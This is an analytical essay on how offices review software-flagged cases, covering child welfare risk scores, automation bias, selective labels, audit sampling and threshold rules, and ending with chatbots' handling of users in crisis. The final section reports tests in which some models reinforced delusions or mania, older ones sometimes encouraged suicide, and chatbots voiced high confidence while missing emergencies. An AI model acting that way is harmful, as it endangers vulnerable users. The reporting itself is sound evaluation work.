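The nearest real example is the report that a hotline screener in Allegheny County sends to a supervisor. It contains the screener's recommendation, the risk score and other information about the case (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*). A supervisor who needs more information can return the report, and the screener may then call the original caller again. Specialists should have the same option, as long as the deadline is not extended while the frontline looks for answers.

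A recommendation can also influence how the specialist reads everything else. If the note opens with "probably exaggerating", she may read the whole transcript as an exaggeration. The office can reduce this risk by putting the facts first and the recommendation last.

### A score, a label or neither

The office also has to decide how much of the software's output to show. In Allegheny, screeners see a notice instead of the score when it is extremely high or low, and the score itself in most other cases. Investigators see neither the notice nor the score.

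Reviewers can learn more from a numeric score than from a label, but only if they know what the score means. In Douglas County, Colorado, screening teams saw a score from 1 to 20 beside a chart of how often children with each score later entered foster care. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that the teams discussed only the number (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). One team, unsure about a complex case, looked up the score, saw an 8 and learned nothing from it. An 8 meant that the child had less than a 5 percent chance of entering foster care within two years, which might have helped the team decide. A sentence such as "fewer than 5 in 100 children with this score enter foster care within two years" would have been harder to overlook.

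A label is easier to understand than a number and suits a rule that sets a default, but it can make a prediction seem more certain than it is. Even at a score of 20, the Douglas County tool predicted a 35 percent chance of foster care, so most children labeled "high risk" would stay at home.

The case for showing neither is strongest for investigators. Allegheny County Department of Human Services hides the score from them so that it can't affect their findings or any decision to remove a child. An investigator who knew the score might see an empty refrigerator as neglect in a family that scored 19, but as the result of a bad week in a family that scored 3. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which seeing a model's prediction anchored people's own judgments.

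Hiding the score from investigators also has drawbacks. The score summarises hundreds of records that an investigator may not have time to read, and an investigator sent out on a minor allegation can guess that it was high anyway. But in the trial by Grimon and Mills, children benefited even though investigators did not normally see the score. A reasonable compromise is to show the score to whoever decides on the referral and give the investigator only the facts behind it, such as three earlier reports and a recent arrest.

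### When the displayed scores were wrong

People can rely on software too much, following a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong (automation bias). They can also rely on it too little and ignore useful recommendations, often after seeing the software make mistakes (algorithm aversion).

Until February 2019, a fault in the Allegheny tool caused some live database queries to return zeros wrongly, so a family with earlier reports could appear to have none. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, and the screeners did not know about the fault, which made it possible to study how they responded to wrong scores.

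*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared the displayed scores with scores the researchers recalculated later. Its data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including some from before the tool was introduced. The table gives the share of reports that staff sent for investigation after its introduction.

| Reports | Investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports flagged for investigation by default | 66% |
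| Reports flagged only because the score was wrong | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. They were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have been flagged whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at catching scores that were too high, and investigated most of the families the tool had flagged by mistake.

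The results of the investigations support the screeners' judgment. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case after more than half of the investigations where that score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations.

One weakness is that the researchers recalculated the scores later, after some records had changed. For example, staff may have named a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. If investigations added information that raised the recalculated scores, screeners would look more perceptive than they were. The researchers thought such changes were unlikely to matter as much as the fault.

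The researchers suggest several reasons why screeners caught the errors. Screeners could open the original records, where the data were correct, and had time to read them. They had also learned to screen without a score and had the authority to disagree with the one they were given. The study could not test these explanations separately.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 after, with junior screeners who had started later. Given the same displayed score and similar cases, senior screeners sent more families for investigation. Junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. But the study found no evidence that senior screeners were better at correcting the faulty scores.

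This suggests that people trained after the software arrived can also catch its mistakes. Senior screeners disagreed with the score more often, but the study provides no evidence that they did so in the right cases, so an agency can't treat disagreement as a sign of expertise.

### Information that the score leaves out

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. The workers often relied on facts missing from the model's data. In one case, the score was high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child, so staff sent the case for investigation.

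Workers also considered why a record existed. Several earlier reports can raise a family's score, but they may come from separated parents who keep reporting each other. A screener who has spoken to both parents may recognise this, while the model counts only the reports.

Workers need to know which facts the score already includes to use such knowledge well. A screener who doesn't know whether the score includes a parent's criminal record may count that record twice or not at all. Most of the Allegheny workers knew very little about what went into the score, partly because the county had told them little so that they could not manipulate the inputs. They bet on what the next score would be and discussed surprising scores with colleagues. An office can tell staff which kinds of record the model uses without revealing how much each one adds to the score.

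Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that workers made less racially unequal decisions than the Allegheny tool would have made on its own. The researchers' summary for GroupLens, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes one worker dismissing a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's current situation.

This is compatible with the finding by Rittenhouse and her co-authors that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations, because the two studies use different baselines. The first compares workers who had the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse's compares them with workers before the tool existed. Workers using the tool could have produced a smaller gap than either workers or the tool alone. However, a smaller gap does not show that individual decisions were more accurate, since staff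 can also narrow it by dismissing scores that were right.

### Why a score may change few decisions

Douglas County began a year-long randomised trial of its tool in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. This trial was separate from Grimon and Mills's. Eiermann and colleagues, some of whom also evaluated the Douglas County trial, report that its effects were modest. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

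Transcripts of 41 team meetings, covering 207 reports, help explain why. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. Those with access to the score were told to look at it only after discussing the case. This protected their judgment from anchoring, but by then they had usually made up their minds. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 made a team reconsider a child's unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert the colleagues already dealing with the family.

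Teams never questioned a score that matched their own judgment, but when it didn't match, they looked for flaws in the tool. A team that accepts only the scores it agrees with can't use them to find its own mistakes. Some of the objections were sound, for example that a family already had a social worker, but several workers assumed that parents' criminal records had raised the score, although the tool did not use those records.

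The recordings come from one county soon after the tool's introduction, and the workers knew that researchers would study them. Teams may later have learned to use the score better.

Evidence from another county suggests that a score's influence can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared the two sets of meetings before and after the tool was introduced in December 2021, using about 130,000 records, each covering one child in one report. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose a less intrusive type of assessment more often. It had no clear effect on higher-risk reports, and its other effects shrank over time.

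This design is weaker than a randomised trial. The county had no exact record of which earlier meetings took place in the morning. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of their cases and afternoon teams 37 percent. This gap is in the opposite direction to the tool's estimated effect, so the morning and afternoon meetings probably differed in other ways.

The timing of the score is therefore a trade-off, because workers may anchor on it if they see it first and explain it away if they see it last. An office could ask specialists to write down a provisional decision, look at the score, and then name one fact that would explain any large difference. If they couldn't find one, they would check the records again. This would at least make it harder to dismiss a score based on a guess about how the tool works.

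### When review becomes a formality

In these studies, people improved on the software when they had information it lacked, time to use that information, authority to overrule the software, and colleagues to consult. If any of these is missing, the reviewer may do little more than sign off on the software's output.

A reviewer who sees only the software's inputs has little chance of noticing when they are wrong. If Allegheny's screeners had seen only the false zeros, they could not have found the earlier reports. An AI summary of an asylum interview could cause the same problem if the specialist can't open the transcript.

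Access to the records helps little if specialists don't have time to read them. An Allegheny screener spends 25 to 35 minutes on a typical call and its report. In the western county, a team had one hour for up to four reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on software.

Workers who have the authority to override a recommendation may still not use it if they expect trouble for doing so. One Douglas County team worried that, because of the score, a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a case. Managers can reduce this fear by asking staff for reasons when they follow a recommendation as well as when they override it.

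Colleagues can supply a missing fact or challenge a weak argument, but on busy days in the western county, the lead supervisor decided any leftover reports alone. Colleagues are also an incomplete safeguard, since the Douglas County teams often helped one another find reasons to dismiss a score.

A better test of a review than its override rate is whether specialists override wrong recommendations more often than right ones, because the rate alone doesn't show whether staff close the right cases. The Allegheny fault provided this test by accident. Staff overrode 43 percent of the wrong flags, compared with 34 percent of all flags, so their review helped somewhat but left more than half of the wrong flags in place. An office can run the same test safely by giving specialists old cases with known outcomes and changing the recommendation in some of them.

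### How the mix of cases affects the reviewer

Most methods for deciding which cases to refer assume that a specialist's accuracy does not depend on what else is in the queue. Pesenti and colleagues tested this. They first showed that software often refers one type of case far more than another. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3 percent of the training images, three referral methods sent a person 38 to 48 percent of the images in that class, but only about 10 percent of all images.

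The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who saw an even mix classified 72 percent of the smooth galaxies correctly. When 90 percent of the images were smooth, accuracy on smooth galaxies fell to 62 percent. Accuracy on galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they were in the majority.

After a long run of identical answers, the participants seem to have doubted themselves and switched to the wrong one. They were not copying the software's bias. Students do something similar in multiple-choice tests when the correct answer is "A" several times in a row. Airport screeners tend to make the opposite error, known as the prevalence effect, and miss dangerous objects because they rarely see them.

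Specialists in the invented office, where three in four referrals are needless, could make either error. They might start to see vulnerability in ordinary cases because a long run of ordinary cases feels wrong, or they might stop expecting to find any. Under the looser threshold, only 9 percent of referrals would be vulnerable cases, which is within the range where the prevalence effect typically appears (10 percent or less).

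Participants in the galaxy experiment were members of the public who received no feedback, so trained interviewers may react differently. Still, the office can easily tell specialists roughly what share of referrals turn out to be vulnerable, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest. It can also mix referrals from different triggers so that nobody spends a whole day on near-identical cases.

### Specialists whose accuracy changes

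Specialists' accuracy also varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop. They correctly cleared about 83 percent of the healthy cases early in the morning but only 72 percent by late morning, or about 11 more false alarms for every 100 healthy women.

Two recent methods take such changes into account. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) simulates a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls as the number of reviewed cases grows. In the simulation, only cases sent to the reviewer cause fatigue, and recovery during short breaks is left out. Mou and colleagues' software learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes instead of assuming a fixed pattern, and adjusts based on whether the expert's recent answers were right.

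Under both methods, the software may refer a case to a specialist in the morning but keep the same case in the late afternoon if the specialist's accuracy has fallen below the software's.

Mou and colleagues tested their method on photographs of everyday objects, using simulated experts whose accuracy was modeled on that of three real people. Overall accuracy was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance. They also tested it on chest X-rays and hate speech, but only with simulated experts, and they exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

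An office should not apply this rule directly to vulnerable people, because it would leave a torture survivor with the software if her case arrived at 4 p.m. When a specialist is tired, it is better to send the case to a rested colleague or, if the deadline allows, hold it until morning. The office can also schedule difficult interviews early and limit how many a specialist does in a row.

If the office sends fewer cases to a specialist whose accuracy has fallen, it still has to send her some. Without new decisions from her, it can't tell whether her accuracy has recovered.

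Tracking accuracy also requires knowing the correct answers, which asylum and child welfare offices often never learn. In the photograph experiment, most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. The loss from withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers was at most 0.36 percentage points, as long as the expert followed that pattern. An office could therefore get much of the benefit from a sensible timetable, without keeping a running score for each specialist. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and relying on a timetable would avoid that danger.

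## Finding the cases the triggers missed

Specialists in the invented office review 650 referrals a month and find that 490 were needless. They never see the other 9,350 cases, so they don't learn from their work that 40 of those people are vulnerable. If the office learns only from its referrals, it will know a lot about needless referrals but almost nothing about the vulnerable people its triggers missed.

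### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the correct answer for a case, such as whether the person was vulnerable. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if it releases the defendant. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test to only some patients. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from research on child welfare, content moderation, hiring and policing.

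Collecting more labels from referred cases does not help determine how many vulnerable people the triggers missed, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Two offices could have identical referred cases even if every unreferred person is ordinary in the first and vulnerable in the second. Specialists in both offices would see the same thing, so any method that uses only their findings must give both offices the same answer. To be safe for the second office, that answer has to allow for 9,350 missed cases.

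The same gap affects software that learns when to defer to a specialist. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can measure the accuracy of the human or the machine on cases without a label.

### How retraining can hide a blind spot

The problem can get worse when developers retrain the software on specialists' findings. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a deliberately simple example, retold here as a story about a lender. Every applicant would repay a loan, but only 10 percent have a long credit history. The lender's model has one adjustable weight, and raising it favours applicants with a long history and counts against everyone else.

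The lender accepts only the applicants with a long history, and they all repay. Retraining on their records pushes the weight to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives these applicants a 99.3 percent chance of repaying and the other 90 percent of applicants a 0.7 percent chance, although they would all have repaid too. Training on everyone would have set the weight to zero, giving every applicant a 50 percent chance, which is also wrong but is not a confident prediction.

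In the office, the equivalent of a credit history might be a medical report in the file. Developers would make matters worse if they recorded every unreferred case as "not vulnerable", because the 40 missed people would be mislabelled in the training data and the system would learn to miss others like them.

Bad luck in the first few reviews can have a similar effect. Saketos and colleagues tested a system that relied on its early averages, running it 100 times on the same mathematics task. Its excess loss compared with the best policy ranged from 11 to 10,658 and tended to be highest in the runs with the fewest referrals.

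Two methods can partly make up for missing labels. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* uses experts' consistent judgments to supplement the recorded outcomes, but this can't reveal a kind of case that all the experts miss. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume a range of possible answers for each unlabelled case and train the model against the worst answer in that range. In their lending experiment, this worked nearly as well as having every label. But choosing a useful range requires evidence about the cases the office did not refer.

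### What a random audit can show

The most direct evidence comes from an audit, in which specialists review a random sample of unreferred cases. Lawyers do something similar when they use software to search a large collection of documents for a lawsuit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how they sample the unreviewed documents to estimate "elusion", the proportion of those documents that are relevant.

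Suppose the office's specialists audit 300 of the 9,350 unreferred cases. On average, the sample will include 1.3 of the 40 vulnerable people, and it has about a 27 percent chance of including none. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the trigger misses nobody.

Finding no vulnerable people in 300 reviews limits how many the triggers could have missed. If a share *p* of the unreferred people were vulnerable, the chance of finding none in 300 would be about (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The office can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of its unreferred cases, or about 94 people, are vulnerable. (The exact formula for a sample drawn from a fixed pool gives 91.) Dividing 3 by the number of reviews that found no one vulnerable gives a quick estimate of this percentage limit.

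If there were 94 missed cases, the trigger would have caught 160 of 254 vulnerable people, or 63 percent, compared with the true figure of 80 percent. A manager could accurately report that at least 99 percent of unreferred cases are ordinary even if the trigger missed more than a third of vulnerable people.

The audit will most likely find one vulnerable person. The limit then rises to about 145 missed cases, so the office could be sure only that its trigger catches at least 52 percent of vulnerable cases.

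A more precise answer requires many more reviews. To rule out 40 or more missed cases, the office would need about 675 reviews, none of which finds a missed case. Halving that threshold roughly doubles the number of reviews needed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that, without further assumptions, no method of choosing which cases to audit can do fundamentally better.

Staffing limits the size of the audit. Five specialists can close 840 cases a month and receive 650 referrals, which leaves room for at most 190 audit reviews. Specialists can do these when referrals are slow, so the audit need not delay referrals much. At 150 reviews a month, the office would review 3,600 cases in two years and expect to find about 15 vulnerable people. That result would support the claim that the trigger misses at most about 60 vulnerable cases a month and catches at least 73 percent of them, provided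 that neither the trigger nor the caseload changed in those two years.

These calculations also assume that specialists recognise every vulnerable person in the sample. If they recognise only 60 percent, the limit after a clean sample of 300 rises from 94 to 94/0.6, or about 157, and the trigger may catch only half of vulnerable people. Rereading the file is a poor way to identify someone like the torture survivor whose papers look routine, so a specialist has to speak to her. The office should let people decline such an interview, but people with the most to hide or fear may be the most likely to decline.

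### Sampling more heavily below the threshold

The office can find more missed cases with the same number of reviews by concentrating on cases that scored just below the threshold. Under the looser threshold considered earlier, it would refer another 1,500 cases, 30 of them vulnerable. The other 10 vulnerable people are among the remaining 7,850 cases.

| How the office divides 300 reviews | From the 1,500 cases just below the threshold | From the other 7,850 | Vulnerable people found, on average |
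|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 48 | 252 | 1.3 |
| Mostly near the threshold | 200 | 100 | 4.1 |

The second method finds three times as many vulnerable people and helps the office decide whether to loosen the threshold. If 4 of the 200 cases near the threshold are vulnerable, the best estimate of the rate in that group is 2 percent, with an upper limit of about 4.5 percent. Both are below the 5 percent at which a referral is worth making, so the office should leave the threshold where it is.

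But the second method gives much less information about low-scoring cases. If reviewers check 100 of them and find nobody vulnerable, as many as 230 vulnerable people could still be among the 7,850, compared with about 90 if they check 252 and find nobody. An office that samples only near the threshold will miss the software's most confident mistakes, because those have low scores.

The office therefore needs to audit some cases from the whole unreferred pool. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which discusses the same problem in AI systems that filter their own actions, recommends auditing at a known rate that does not depend on the model's scores. To estimate its total misses, the office also has to correct for uneven sampling. Each vulnerable person found near the threshold represents 7.5 cases (1,500/200), while one found among the low scores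 represents 78.5.

### Evidence from later events

An audit shows whether a specialist would have recognised a vulnerable person, but not what happened to people nobody referred. Independent records can help show this, especially if neither the frontline nor the specialists create them. The hospital data in the Colorado trial are the best example in child welfare.

Even hospital records are an imperfect measure of maltreatment. Doctors' diagnoses undercount it, and the trial's control group had only about 12 visits with such a diagnosis per 1,000 children. Grimon and Mills therefore also counted more common kinds of visit, though many of these have innocent causes. A family that avoids doctors can also look safe in the records, so they tested whether access to the score had changed how often children went to hospital for any reason, and found no significant change. Cancer admissions, which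 a screening decision should not affect, also showed no significant change, but they were too rare for a strong test.

*Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) checks a different Allegheny model against deaths and near-deaths. This model selects the 5 percent of newborns at highest risk of removal by age three, so the county can offer their families its most intensive support. Children in this group were 5.5 times as likely as others to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. The developers had not trained the model on these events, so the result is good evidence that it predicts more than the decisions of agencies and judges.

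Because the priority group is so small, the same result implies that more than three-quarters of the deaths and near-deaths were outside it. For removals, the share was 46 percent. The estimate for deaths and near-deaths is rough because there were only about 93 among 52,520 births. Some of the deaths were also accidents that no support programme would have prevented. The researchers could see mothers' emergency visits only for the 14,562 enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so they could not use those visits to check whether the model missed better-off families.

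Repeat reports are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Children in the Colorado trial had an average of 2.2 reports over 17 months, so a second report alone is weak evidence that the first decision was wrong. The lack of a second report is also weak evidence that the decision was right, because an isolated child may suffer serious harm without anyone calling again.

Complaints and appeals come from people who know something went wrong and have the energy to pursue it. Someone who was never referred may not know the office has specialists. As with platforms' reversal rates, the share of complaints that succeed does not show how many mistakes the office made. A single complaint can still reveal a fault that affects many people, such as a form that loses answers in one language.

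Reviews of deaths examine cases in far more detail than any audit does, but they start from the worst outcomes. Suppose a review finds that eight children who died had each been the subject of an earlier report about an absent parent. If the agency closed 4,000 such reports, a new trigger for absent parents would refer 500 families for each death. Without those 4,000 cases for comparison, reviewers who know the outcome will think the warning signs were clearer than they were.

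The office can also plant test cases. It might take the files of known torture survivors, replace "torture" with "what happened in the prison", and count how many the trigger still catches. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to use such a test to calculate an upper limit on the share of cases missed, but the limit applies only to the kinds of change tested. The original cases must also be a fair sample of all vulnerable people. If they come only from past referrals, they will resemble cases the trigger already catches. Staff must be able to remove a planted case before it takes up specialist time that a real person needs.

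### Missed-case rates by group

A trigger's average performance can hide a group for which it works poorly. Many offices compare referral rates across groups because, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, this requires no labels, but equal rates do not mean that the trigger protects each group equally well.

Suppose half of the office's applicants need an interpreter. The trigger refers the same number of people from each half:

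| | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Referrals | 325 (6.5%) | 325 (6.5%) |
| Vulnerable people | 100 | 100 |
| Vulnerable people referred | 95 | 65 |
| Missed cases | 5 | 35 |
| Missed-case rate | 5% | 35% |

The trigger misses vulnerable people seven times as often when they need an interpreter. Among the people referred, however, specialists find that 20 percent of those who need an interpreter are vulnerable, compared with 29 percent of those who don't. A manager who saw only the referral figures might wrongly conclude that the office refers too many people who need an interpreter, and raise the threshold for referring them.

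A model can miss a larger share of true cases in one group than in another even when a score means the same thing in both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which half of one group and 30 percent of another are true cases. With a 50 percent threshold for both groups, the model misses 28 percent of true cases in the first and 53 percent in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30 percent reduces its missed share of true cases to 27 percent, but the model then wrongly flags 27 percent of that group's ordinary cases, up from 9 percent.

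No threshold removes every such difference unless the groups have the same share of true cases or the model is perfect. For a test that only leads to a second look, equal missed-case rates may matter most. In child welfare, the second look can harm a family, so an agency should also compare needless referrals.

Measuring how often the triggers miss cases in a small group requires a separate sample. If a group makes up 2 percent of the office's unreferred cases, a random audit of 300 will include about six cases from that group. *ProxyGuard* (2026) calculates that finding 500 members of such a group may require screening about 25,000 records. The office can instead select cases at random within the group, though a sample of 300 would take nearly two months of the group's unreferred cases.

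### Rules for changing a threshold

Someone answerable for missed cases should decide whether to change a threshold. The manager who pays for reviews sees the cost of every needless referral but may never hear about the people the trigger missed. Developers can estimate the error rates, but they have no special authority to decide how many reviews are worth doing to prevent one serious harm. Whoever decides should record the evidence and the date of the next audit.

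The invented office already has specialists' findings on the cases it would stop referring if it tightened its threshold. In those cases, 9 percent of the people are vulnerable, so the office should not tighten it. The office has no findings on the cases it would start referring if it loosened the threshold, so it needs to audit cases just below the threshold first.

Loosening the threshold sends more cases to specialists, who soon find out whether the change was worthwhile. But if the threshold is tightened, specialists no longer see the cases it excludes, so a mistake can last for years.

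The office should choose the candidate thresholds and an acceptable limit on missed cases before it looks at the audit results. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, three versions of a filter send 15, 30 and 38 percent of documents to reviewers. If an audit of 300 excluded documents for each version finds none that are relevant, the upper bounds on missed documents are 1.16, 0.95 and 0.84 percent of the whole collection. With an acceptable limit of 1 percent, the second version is the best choice because it meets the limit with the least review work. Testing more versions requires larger samples because it is more likely that one will pass by luck. To show that at most 1 percent of the excluded items are relevant, an office needs 299 reviews that find no relevant items if it tests one version, but 528 for each version if it tests ten.

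If developers redesign the trigger to catch the missed cases, they need a new sample to test it. The redesigned trigger will do well on the old sample because they built it to catch those cases.

The office also needs a way to reverse a change to the threshold. Suppose it stops referring a group of 400 cases a month because only 3 percent were vulnerable. It could still send a random 100 of them to specialists each month and agree in advance to restore the old threshold if 8 or more are vulnerable. If the true share stays at 3 percent, the sample would reach 8 by chance in about 1 month in 100. If the share rises to 9 percent, for example after a coup, there is about a 69 percent chance that the office would restore the threshold in the first month.

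Restoring the old threshold protects only future applicants. The software should keep a list of everyone the old threshold would have referred, so specialists can go back to them while there is still time to help.

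## Applying the rules to chatbots and AI agents

People sometimes tell a chatbot what they hide from everyone else. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's story about her death, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In a case like hers, only the chatbot can refer the person, because she has told nobody else.

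An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it also carries out tasks, such as booking an interview or closing a file. It may complete a request that a human clerk would have stopped to ask about.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began offering adults a feature called Trusted Contact in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

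1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
4. A small team of specially trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
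5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It includes no part of the conversation.

The hour covers only OpenAI's part of the process. If the message arrives at 2 a.m., the contact may not read it until morning. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts who can't reach the person to try another way, ask someone else to check, or call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. Neither page describes a step where the contact confirms reading the message, so the reviewers may never learn whether anyone acted.

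The feature also protects only people who set it up in advance. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that NPR had trouble locating the feature and warns that someone already in crisis may find it difficult to set up.

Trusted Contact grew out of an earlier system for teenagers, which alerts parents who have linked their account to their child's when there are signs of acute distress. Adults choose their own contact, but a teenager's alert goes to a parent, who may be the person the teenager fears. Psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American middle schoolers and found that children used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers", according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). A safer design would send the case to a child protection specialist first when the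 conversation suggests the danger is at home.

Other companies describe less. In statements to Axios, Anthropic mentioned classifiers that recognise signs of crisis and show sources of support in real time, and Google mentioned crisis support in its AI tools. Neither statement mentions passing a case to a person.

Legal duties are patchy. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page from the maker of a mental health app, counts two American state laws that require a crisis protocol. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a law journal post, proposes a legal framework for reporting serious threats against others online. The EU requires hosting companies to report suspected crimes that threaten life, but it is less clear that a private exchange with a chatbot counts as hosting. Lawsuits also put pressure on companies. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides,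 and Florida has sued OpenAI.

### Helpline numbers and referrals

A referral is complete only when a human has accepted the case. A chatbot that shows a helpline number has not completed one, because the person in crisis still has to contact the helpline.

| Arrangement | Who has to act next | Who notices if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot shows a helpline number | The person in crisis | Nobody |
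| Company notifies a friend or parent | The friend or parent | Possibly nobody |
| Office transfers the case to a specialist who must accept it | A named specialist | The office, when acceptance is overdue |

Kelly Zuromski, a researcher at the helpline Crisis Text Line, has said it is uncertain who follows through on a chatbot's suggestion and whether the handoff works (Voss, 2026, *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*). A helpline number is still worth showing every time because it is free, works at any hour and leaves the person in control, but a company shouldn't count showing it as a referral.

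### How well chatbots recognise a crisis

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an independent test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The models, released between May 2024 and July 2026, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

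Newer models did much better in obvious crises. They almost never encouraged suicide, and they helped users reach human support more often. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce also found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions sold to developers, apart from their banners showing sources of help.

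Judging how urgent a case is seems to be harder. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of AI and gave each one to 15 chatbots from eight developers. The chatbots, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received all the relevant facts of each case in a single message and chose one of four levels of urgency.

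| Correct level | Chatbots chose it | Chose a more urgent level | Chose a less urgent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | – | 6% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 percent), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified that the person was deteriorating badly, but assigned the lower level because there was no active suicidal intent or current violence. The other 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage. If an agent called for immediate help whenever one of these models assigned the top level, it would do so in almost half of the cases that could have waited a day or two.

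Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more. But the chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between urgency levels. Adjusting those lines for each chatbot improved accuracy without causing more missed emergencies, so an office could avoid some needless referrals just by recalibrating. The chatbots rated their own confidence "high" in 95.6 percent of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so referring only low-confidence answers to a reviewer would have caught none of them.

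The benchmark is easier than real life in one respect, because the chatbots never had to ask questions to get the facts. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own chatbot.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, tested what 25 models from ten developers do after they recognise a crisis (reported in TIME in October 2026 by Nix, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*). Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and, for each one, a checklist of what a good reply should contain. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 percent. Muse Spark also wrote the longest replies, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh.

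In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. The researchers read 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5 percent offered some route to a human. If that sample is typical, models offered no such route in about 2 percent of all fully recognised crises, so Voss overstates the problem by describing it as a failure to refer people to help. Generic or incomplete advice was more common. In about a fifth of the longer conversations in the sample, the model mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its final reply.

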